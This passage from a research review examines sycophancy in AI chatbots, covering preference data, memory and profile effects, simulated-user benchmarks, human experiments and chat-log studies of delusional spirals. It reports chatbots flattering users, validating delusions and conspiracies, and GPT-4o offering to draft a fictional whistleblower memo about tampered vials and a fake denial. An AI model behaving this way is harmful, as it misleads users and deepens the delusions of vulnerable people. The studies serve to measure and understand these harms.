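More recent work at Meta found a weaker preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used three collections of human ratings to compare how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.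 Ties were the most common outcome in all three, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

A small average preference doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause, since optimization can enlarge a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on these ratings. Their comparison suggests that the preference depends on who rates the answers and what the raters think they are judging.

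Developers can also have another language model rate answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 desirable values, such as empathy, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each set of criteria and on its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, models trained towards the values showed inappropriate agreement in 39.9 per cent of cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models trained towards the opposites. This gap of 3 percentage points had grown from 0.3 after 10 steps. Twenty values picked at random gave gaps in both directions, so the problem lies in how particular values are worded, not in kindness itself.

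### What builds up during use

Training sets a chatbot's starting tendencies, which context can strengthen or weaken. To measure the effect of context, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement and attributed them to invented people. Each of 14 models received one message at a time and gave a single answer. In some conditions, the message followed a one-paragraph profile of the user, a conversation of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or both. A language model judged whether each answer failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, and its verdicts matched human ones about 92 per cent of the time.

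| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content and no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

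Length alone therefore did no harm in this test, but personal content did, even when the conversation came from a different invented person. The user's own profile had the largest effect when it was placed directly before the message, and it raised agreement in all 14 models.

Using invented people makes the comparison controlled but artificial. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real interactions from 38 users and also found the largest increases in sycophancy with memory profiles, including 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they found that some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context that came from no user. They also found that models adopted a user's viewpoint more only when they could correctly infer it from the context.

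Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied how open to disagreement the user seemed. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from the least open users and 14.0 per cent of those from the most open. If the same holds as one person becomes less open during a conversation, the chatbot will correct her less even though she needs more correction. The loop gain would then rise with her conviction, which might speed up the loop. However, the test compared separate messages and did not follow anyone over time.

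Stored memory may have a similar effect. Memory systems extract snippets from a conversation and insert the relevant ones into later contexts. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular systems, and the results suggest that they may increase sycophancy. In the baker's case, a snippet might read "plans to sell 200 loaves a week" without recording that the chatbot supplied the number. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase.

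A chatbot's character may also drift. Developers train it to behave as a helpful assistant, but the underlying model can play many other parts, and the conversation so far affects which one it plays. When developers deliberately change one trait, others can change too. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training chatbots to be more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate incorrect beliefs. A user who draws a chatbot into a warmer, more intimate role might cause some of the same side effects, but the study changed the chatbots through training, so it can't confirm this.

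### Conversations with simulated users

To see whether these tendencies add up over many turns, researchers had a chatbot talk to a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play a human user. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 such conversations of ten turns each, with separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing the user and the chatbot. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, but all opened with the same worry, that colleagues had left them out of a team lunch. Another copy of the model rated how paranoid each message was, from 1 to 10.

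Paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted paranoia in the user's next one with a coefficient of 0.374, and the coefficient in the other direction was 0.450. Both estimates control for each side's own earlier messages. Their product is about 0.17, so these two paths alone return only about a sixth of a deviation after a full pass, far below a loop gain of 1. Sustained growth would also require each side's influence on its own later messages, or a steady push from the instructions.

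Dohnány and colleagues used instructions to push the chatbot into one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. The personas were meant to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long exchange, so the simulation assumes that the chatbot's character drifts and examines what follows.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots, with their default characters, on scripted user messages. A clinician wrote 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, in which a lonely or curious person forms a delusion, withdraws from other people and finally asks for help with a harmful plan. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it stayed neutral and 2 if it validated or extended the delusion. The average was 0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.88. Because only three scores were possible, these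 figures imply that most replies took a side, with roughly 35 per cent validating the delusion, 22 per cent staying neutral and 44 per cent challenging it. Chatbots did worse when the scripted user hinted at the delusion and the plan instead of stating them openly.

In Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, the openly available language model Kimi K2 plays a user who can react to what the chatbot writes. Each conversation lasts 20 turns and starts from one of 30 prompts on topics such as conspiracies, AI consciousness or a new theory of physics. GPT-5 scores every chatbot reply for behaviours such as pushback, escalation and reinforcement of delusions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, borrowed this design but had research assistants paste the messages by hand into the ChatGPT website. They also ran the conversations through the API,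 the programming interface that most researchers use, for a total of 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 810 conversations across nine chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, mania or depression, with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky action. The researchers tested for what they call a *vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop*, in which support that would suit most people reinforces the psychological mechanism behind a particular user's difficulty. For example, validation that would comfort most people may confirm a user's delusion.

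| Test | Who plays the user | Turns | What is scored | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohnány and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 10 | Paranoia of both sides | GPT-4o-mini |
| Au Yeung and colleagues | A clinician's script | 12 | Confirming delusions, enabling harm, offering help | GPT-4o-mini |
| Spiral-Bench | Kimi K2 | 20 | Nine behaviours, good and bad | GPT-5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 20 | Eight behaviours, good and bad | Two research assistants and GPT-5 |
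| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 10 | 13 kinds of mental-health risk | Claude models, checked against clinicians |

### How conversations develop

Weilnhammer and colleagues measured concerning behaviour on a ten-point scale and found that it increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe throughout, some worsened gradually, some went wrong after the first turn and stayed that way, and some recovered. These patterns cannot be seen in a single-prompt test, which scores one answer per question. However, single-prompt tests make it easier to identify what caused a change. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a profile to an otherwise identical message, they knew that the profile had caused the change in the response, whereas in a free conversation each chatbot soon receives different messages.

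Totals can also hide how a chatbot's behavior changes during a conversation. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. The same number of referrals is more useful when they come as the user's beliefs grow more extreme.

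GPT-4o also added material, much as the baker's chatbot did. In one conversation about vaccine conspiracies, it offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials, and later a fake official denial to go with it.

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested whether one reply can change the course of a conversation. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one, then continued both versions of the conversation and compared them. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning in the calmer version, and the difference lasted over the following five turns without fading significantly. This fits Mehta and colleagues' finding, from real chat logs, that chatbots strongly influence their own later replies. The test doesn't isolate that influence, because the calmer reply may also have changed what the simulated user wrote next.

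### Newer and older chatbots

Chatbots from 2025 generally did better than their predecessors. On Au Yeung and colleagues' delusion scale, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 0.42 and GPT-4o scored 1.08. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 0.26, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the worst, 1.34. On the ChatGPT website, Kirgis and colleagues counted three times as much harmful behaviour per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, although GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. Weilnhammer and colleagues found improvement in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families but not in xAI's Grok, whose newer version had the highest score of all nine chatbots.

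These three groups and Dohnány and colleagues tested only chatbots from 2025 or earlier. The evidence on models from 2026 comes from tests of single answers. In the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and by 21.4 points for the much older GPT-4o-mini. The test did not measure whether the increase for Claude Opus 4.6 would stay that small over 20 turns with an insistent user.

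Test scores may also not reflect how the product behaves. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it also referred users to help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no simple correction will convert between API and website scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues used only the API, as did Au Yeung and colleagues.

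The test date made an even larger difference. When Paech tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one. Kirgis and colleagues used the same access point and the same 14 opening prompts in October and found helpful behaviours outweighing harmful ones by a similar margin, although the model's name had not changed. A benchmark score therefore describes one product on one date, and even the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 depends on when it was measured.

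The scoring is fairly rough. In both Kirgis and colleagues' study and Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, two people's ratings of individual replies correlated at only 0.41. Language-model judges agreed with a person somewhat better than a second person did, but this may only mean that the models apply the criteria more consistently, since nobody has an independent measure of which replies did harm.

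### The designer's theory of the user

In all of these conversations, the researchers decided in advance how the user would respond to the chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues based their script on four phases through which they think such delusions develop. The scripted person withdraws and makes harmful plans even if the chatbot has challenged every claim, so the test shows how a chatbot handles an escalating user but can't show that the chatbot caused the escalation. Kirgis and colleagues told Kimi K2 to play a "seeker" and did not calibrate it on real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues told their simulated user to plan messages likely to draw out a failure, which gave it a reason to continue where a real person might have lost interest. Some of the rise in concerning behaviour over the turns probably comes from that instruction.

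The loop gain depends on how far the chatbot overstates and how much of that the user takes up. Tests with simulated users can measure the first factor, but the second comes from the instructions and habits of the model that plays the user. The same chatbot can therefore produce a runaway loop or a harmless one, depending on how the user is simulated.

Those habits may not be much like a person's. GPT-4o-mini played every part in the simulation by Dohnány and colleagues. In the test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a user's profile swayed it more than any other model tested, so it may also adopt a chatbot's suggestions more easily than a human would. The choice of model made some difference in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour when a copy of itself played the user and Claude models did the judging, and 1.9 when GPT-5 did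 both. It was the safest of the nine models either way, which suggests that rankings depend less than scores on which models play the user and judge.

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked whether their conversations were realistic. Clinicians rated them 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1 per cent of the exchanges clearly artificial. But a reader can judge whether a message sounds like a patient much more easily than whether that patient would have calmed down after a different reply.

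In one conversation that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-5 repeatedly urged the simulated user to seek help, and the user finally agreed to call a crisis line. The simulated user kept messaging GPT-5 as it reported being in an ambulance and later reaching the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly. A real person would probably have stopped messaging by then.

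## Controlled experiments with people

Experiments with human participants can measure how much of a chatbot's exaggeration a person would adopt, which tests with simulated users don't show. Researchers randomly assign people to different systems and compare how their judgements change. Most of these experiments test only how the system affects the person, but in a few, the person's response also affects what the system does next.

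### A bias learned from people and passed back

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports the experiment closest to a full loop. It used pictures of faces and no chatbot, and had three stages, with different people in the first and third.

In the first stage, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the 100 arrays were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53.08 per cent of the time. Most of this slight bias came from the first quarter of the task.

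In the second stage, the researchers used these 5,000 judgements to train a neural network, a program that learns to classify images from labelled examples. The network classified 65.33 per cent of 300 new arrays as more sad, when only half of them were, a bias of about 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the human judgements.

The cause was noise in the labels. Training pushes a network to match its labels, and only 63 per cent of the participants' judgements were correct. When the faces don't reliably predict the labels, the network can match more labels by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation with two artificial sets of labels, both 53 per cent "more sad". When the labels were otherwise accurate, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random, the network answered "more sad" every time, which matched 53 per cent of the labels,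 the best any policy could do. A system can therefore amplify a bias without being sycophantic.

In the third stage, another 50 people first judged arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. They then judged 300 more arrays in six blocks. After each judgement they saw the network's answer to the same array and could change their own. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 50.72 per cent in the first block to 61.44 per cent in the last. People gave each initial answer before seeing the network's answer to that array, so copying can't explain the rise.

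One pass from people to the network and on to people again multiplied the bias, measured from an even split, by about 2 on average over the six blocks and by about 3.7 in the last block. This loop gain is well above 1, but it was measured over only one pass. Nobody retrained the network on the third group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether a second pass would have added as much. The loop also ran through training, like the loop through ChatGPT's feedback buttons, rather than through a conversation in which a person's own words come back to her.

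Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays. They answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. The researchers also gave two groups a false description of the source of the answers, to find out whether the source or people's beliefs about it mattered more.

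| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI system | 50.7% to 61.4% | 32.7% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | An AI system | 49.0% to 54.6% | 31.8% |
| People | A person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11.3% |

People deferred to human answers almost three times as often when the answers were described as coming from a machine. The bias that people learned over time depended on both the actual source of the answers and the description, and it was largest when the answers came from a real network and were labelled as such.

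Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these images, and chose again. The share of choices for White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. It did not rise in a control group that looked at abstract patterns. The experiment tested only the system's influence on people, because the participants' choices did not affect the images.

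### Evidence that fits the guess

Glickman and Sharot's network gave everyone the same answers, but a chatbot can choose evidence to suit a user's current idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths show why this makes the user's reasoning circular.

Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and must work out the rule behind them. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and a 40 per cent chance that it is "any even numbers". Suppose also that a quarter of the sequences that fit the second rule go up by two. She tells the chatbot that she thinks the numbers go up by two, and it offers 8-10-12 because that fits her guess. She treats the example as if it were drawn at random from the sequences that fit the true rule. Since it would then be four times as likely under her rule as under the other,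 her odds rise from 1.5 to 6, a probability of 86 per cent. A second such example raises this to 96 per cent. But neither example was evidence for her rule, because the chatbot would have offered both whichever rule was true.

Across many users the changes cancel out. If people name each rule as often as they believe it, 60 per cent name the first rule and move to 86 per cent confidence in it. The other 40 per cent name the second rule and get an example of that. For a quarter of them, the example happens to go up by two, and they also move to 86 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent of all users see something like 2-8-14 and drop the first rule. The average confidence in it is 0.7 × 86 per cent, or 60 per cent, exactly where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result:

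average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, d₀ is the evidence the user had at the start, and d₁ is the example the chatbot chose to fit her guess. If the examples had been drawn fairly from the second rule, average confidence in the first rule would have dropped from 60 to 21 per cent after one example.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence of three numbers, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the second and third sequences.

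| Condition | Where the next sequence came from | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A fixed list of even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | The chatbot's own choice, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default | The chatbot's own choice, with no instructions about the choice | 5.9% |

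Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 in the default one. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and by 56.8 in the random one. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they were much less likely to think they had found it.

This experiment reproduces a full conversational loop on a small scale, because the participant's guess affects the next sequence and that sequence affects her next guess. In the random condition, her guess no longer affects the chatbot's response but the rest of the task stays the same, and the unwarranted confidence disappears. But the loop ran only twice, the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, and participants had nothing at stake in a rule about numbers.

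The gap in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming conditions could be due to chance, though the gap in confidence is far too large for that. In the random condition, 16.1 per cent of participants left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming condition, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Flattery may not explain the default chatbot's poor result. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, and supply examples that fit it. The chatbot instructed to praise people did somewhat better than the default one, so praise was probably not the main problem.

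### Quarrels and political opinions

Other experiments used personal conflicts instead of number puzzles. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of these, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns.

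Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. People who had read a sycophantic reply rated themselves as more in the right than people who had read a critical one, by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. After the live conversation, the difference was 1.04 points. Their willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship was lower by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of the sycophantic group apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the other group.

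Eight turns with a chatbot thus had less effect than one written reply. People who discuss a quarrel of their own know far more about it than the chatbot does, which may make their minds harder to change. Because participants gave their ratings only at the end, the experiment can't show whether the effect grew from turn to turn.

The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to a stated intention. Participants who had received sycophantic replies were 13 per cent more willing to return to the same source with similar questions, and they rated its answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. If they acted on that intention, flattery would draw them back for more, creating a slower feedback loop across conversations. The experiments did not follow participants long enough to show whether they did.

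A larger uncertainty is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as implicit approval. The differences could therefore come from flattery making people more self-righteous, criticism making them less so, or both. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot and had a second pass of the model remove any approving language from its replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one did. Blame and willingness to apologize are different measures, but the result suggests that criticism may account for a good part of the gap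 that Cheng and colleagues found.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second to one that questioned them, and a third to one with no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and asked about abortion, immigration and healthcare.

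Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of the chatbot's facts from those of its approval. The one-sided selection of facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while approval mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This result supports the mathematical models in which a bot misleads people by selecting true statements. Praise for her bread might have kept the baker talking, but a one-sided account of the local market would have done more to convince her to resign.

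### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether effects that appear after one conversation fade or build up over time. They assigned 1,364 people, representative of the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They chose topics from a list of 16 doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All the chatbots ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was already an old model when the experiments took place in early 2026.

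The sycophantic chatbot had small effects. On a seven-point scale, the gap between its users' inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. Its users rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both differences are about a fifth of a standard deviation. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also felt more understood by it and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

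There was little sign of escalation. The shift in where people would turn for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures taken after every conversation, only the feeling of being understood increased over the three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly, and on average was no higher than with the neutral chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves further above the average person, unlike participants in the shorter experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

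These null results are the best available evidence against the idea that ordinary flattery makes ordinary users steadily surer of themselves. However, they come from a setup that lacked two parts of the feedback loop. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations, so context could not build up from one session to the next. Participants also picked from a list of separate dilemmas, so they did not have to return to the same belief or plan twelve times. The results may therefore not apply to someone like a baker who discusses the same business plan every other day with a chatbot that remembers it.

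A shorter experiment from the same paper suggests that sycophancy could also remove a check on the feedback loop, because someone who feels finished with a question has less reason to look for outside evidence. After one chatbot conversation about a personal problem, 592 participants said how they expected a talk with a particular friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough, by 0.26 standard deviations, and expected making the other person understand to take more effort, by 0.18 standard deviations. In the three-week experiment, though, the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people than the neutral group did.

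Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in participants' general well-being between the three chatbots. They note that some other trials of similar length had similar results, including the one in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025).

### Experiments in which the system helped

People can pick up accuracy from an algorithm as well as bias. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and saw an algorithm's estimate only after giving their own. With an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points. With one that overstated the answer by about 25 points, their own bias towards the right grew from 0.62 to 2.66. Each participant did only 30 trials with each algorithm, and both effects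 were larger with more exposure. When other groups of 50 used just one of the algorithms for five blocks, the gain in accuracy reached 3.55 points and the bias reached 5.03.

Chatbots can also weaken people's beliefs. Rathje and colleagues found that a short conversation with a disagreeable chatbot made political attitudes less extreme. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported a similar but lasting effect on false beliefs. A system that argues against a user's belief pushes the loop gain below 1, at least while the conversation lasts.

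In experiments, however, the researchers choose the chatbot. Rathje and colleagues found that when participants could choose, they consistently preferred sycophantic models to disagreeable ones, which they considered highly biased. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot for three turns each, without labels. Of these, 54.6 per cent said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A chatbot that corrects people may therefore work well in a trial but lose users when they are free to choose another.

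The strongest challenge to the worry about flattery comes from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences (abstract reproduced on the website Human Progress). The AI system was measurably sycophantic. It flattered users and gave more reasons for what they were already inclined to do than against it. Yet its advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to the predictions of most of the experts the researchers surveyed.

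One possible explanation is that people had already thought of most of the reasons on their own side. If a reply gives a user three reasons for her choice and one against it, and she already knew the first three, only the fourth is new to her. On this account, slanted advice can moderate a decision as long as it includes some of the other side. It becomes more dangerous when the supporting reasons are also new to the user, as "unmet demand" was to the baker, or when the chatbot gives no opposing reasons.

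### Noticing flattery and discounting it

If users recognized flattery and gave it less weight, they would counteract the chatbot's part in the feedback loop. Some clearly do recognize it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described comparing its answers with those of other chatbots, asking the same question from opposite sides, and pretending to be someone else. One user, who was building a startup, proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported those too.

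This was not an experiment, and Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the collection mostly contains posts by people who had noticed it and can't show what share of users do. Many participants in the experiments did not notice it. In the study by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described theirs as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants in the experiment with moving dots also misjudged how they had been influenced. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had shifted their estimates by the same amount.

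Users who report less trust in an AI system may be no harder to influence. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner lowered trust, because people found so much agreement inauthentic. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm, human-like style reduced the extra trust in the adviser's integrity that flattery earned, but it did not significantly change how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to apologize. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person also lowered trust without changing the reply's influence on their judgements. The earlier experiment with warning labels had the same result.

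### What researchers may not try

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into a delusion or a ruinous decision, so controlled experiments measure small shifts in people who are mostly well. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues say they asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures, and chose ambiguous situations in which people's views could still change. The low stakes keep the measured harm small, and the ambiguity may make people look easier to influence than they would be about something they were sure of.

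Whether a small shift in the laboratory is the start of a severe spiral depends on what happens in later passes through the feedback loop. Researchers who take only one measurement after one conversation can't distinguish a loop that would have kept growing from one that had already stopped.

The three-week trial, with about 340 people in each group, was also too small to reliably detect rare outcomes. If a sycophantic chatbot led one user in a thousand into a serious delusion within three weeks, the trial would probably have included no such case. Ibrahim and colleagues did check whether some people were more susceptible than others, but found no stronger effects among those with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice. None of these traits is a measure of a tendency towards psychosis or mania, the conditions under which chatbots' behaviour deteriorated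 most steeply with simulated users. A trial that assigned a flattering chatbot to people with that tendency would be more informative, but no responsible researcher could run it because of the risk to participants.

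## Studies of real conversation logs

Researchers can use chat logs to study conversations they could not ethically set up, including some in which a user lost touch with reality. People who came to harm have donated their chat histories to researchers, who can follow these severe cases message by message. AI companies have also searched large samples of ordinary conversations to estimate how often such cases occur.

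### Nineteen people who reported harm

Mehta and colleagues studied 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes the contents of the same logs. Some of the 19 belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, and others came through contacts in the media. Ten had mostly used GPT-4o, one had mostly used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. One person's conversations make up 31 per cent of the messages, and two people's make up almost half.

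Because there were so many messages, the researchers used a language model to label them. The model was given each message with the three before it, and labelled the message delusional if it expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes, fiction and hypothetical remarks did not count. The model labelled 15.3 per cent of user messages and 28.6 per cent of chatbot messages as delusional.

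Three people then rated a sample of the messages. At least two of the three agreed with 75 per cent of the model's "delusional" labels for chatbot messages and 67 per cent of those for user messages. The model found 82 per cent of the chatbot messages that the raters considered delusional and 80 per cent of the user messages. Moore and colleagues' tables show that these figures are based on only 20 chatbot messages and 20 user messages.

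### How influence builds up and decays

In Mehta and colleagues' model, every delusional message adds some influence to the conversation, and this influence then decays. Two equations give the log-odds that the next message will be delusional:

user's next message: α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

chatbot's next message: α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

H stands for the human and C for the chatbot. In each pair of letters, the first is the source of the influence and the second is the recipient, so CH is the path from chatbot to user. The baseline α gives the log-odds when no earlier delusional message has any effect. The quantity z is the influence that has built up along a path, and β is the weight it carries. Before each of the recipient's messages, z changes as follows:

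new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + u)

Here λ is the rate of decay. For a path between the two parties, u is the number of delusional messages the source has sent since the recipient's last message. For self-influence, u is 1 if the recipient's own last message was delusional and 0 otherwise. Every z resets to zero when a new conversation begins. Each person has their own α and β, but the decay rates are the same for everyone, so the people with the longest logs affect those rates most.

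The table gives the average strengths and the half-lives, measured in the recipient's messages. The last two columns, calculated from the equations, show how much the log-odds of the recipient's next message rise.

| Path | Strength β | Half-life | Rise after one delusional message | Rise after a long unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
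| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |

The user's influence on the chatbot has the largest immediate effect of the four (first column), but more than three quarters of it has decayed by the chatbot's next reply. By the third message, it is weaker than the chatbot's influence on the user, which starts lower and fades more slowly.

The last column shows why slow decay matters. At λ = 0.27, 76 per cent of a message's influence survives each step. If the chatbot has sent a long run of delusional messages and the user has sent none, the accumulated influence is 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ and so on, or about 3.2. Multiplied by the strength of 1.25, this raises the log-odds of another delusional message by about 4. The log-odds therefore rise from the chatbot's average baseline of −2.57, a probability of 7 per cent, to about 1.46, or 81 per cent.

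The same calculation shows how much the chatbot's replies add to a user's probability of sending a delusional message. The baseline probability is about 5 per cent. It rises to about 50 per cent after a long run of the user's own delusional messages, and to 72 per cent if the chatbot's replies have also been delusional throughout.

### Whether the average loop sustains itself

Mehta and colleagues report averages that allow a rough estimate of the loop gain, though they don't calculate it themselves. By this estimate, one delusional message from either side, in a conversation with no others, leads directly to an average of only 0.3 to 0.4 more, so the effect should usually fade. A delusional message has more effect once such messages are common, because a given rise in log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near 50 per cent.

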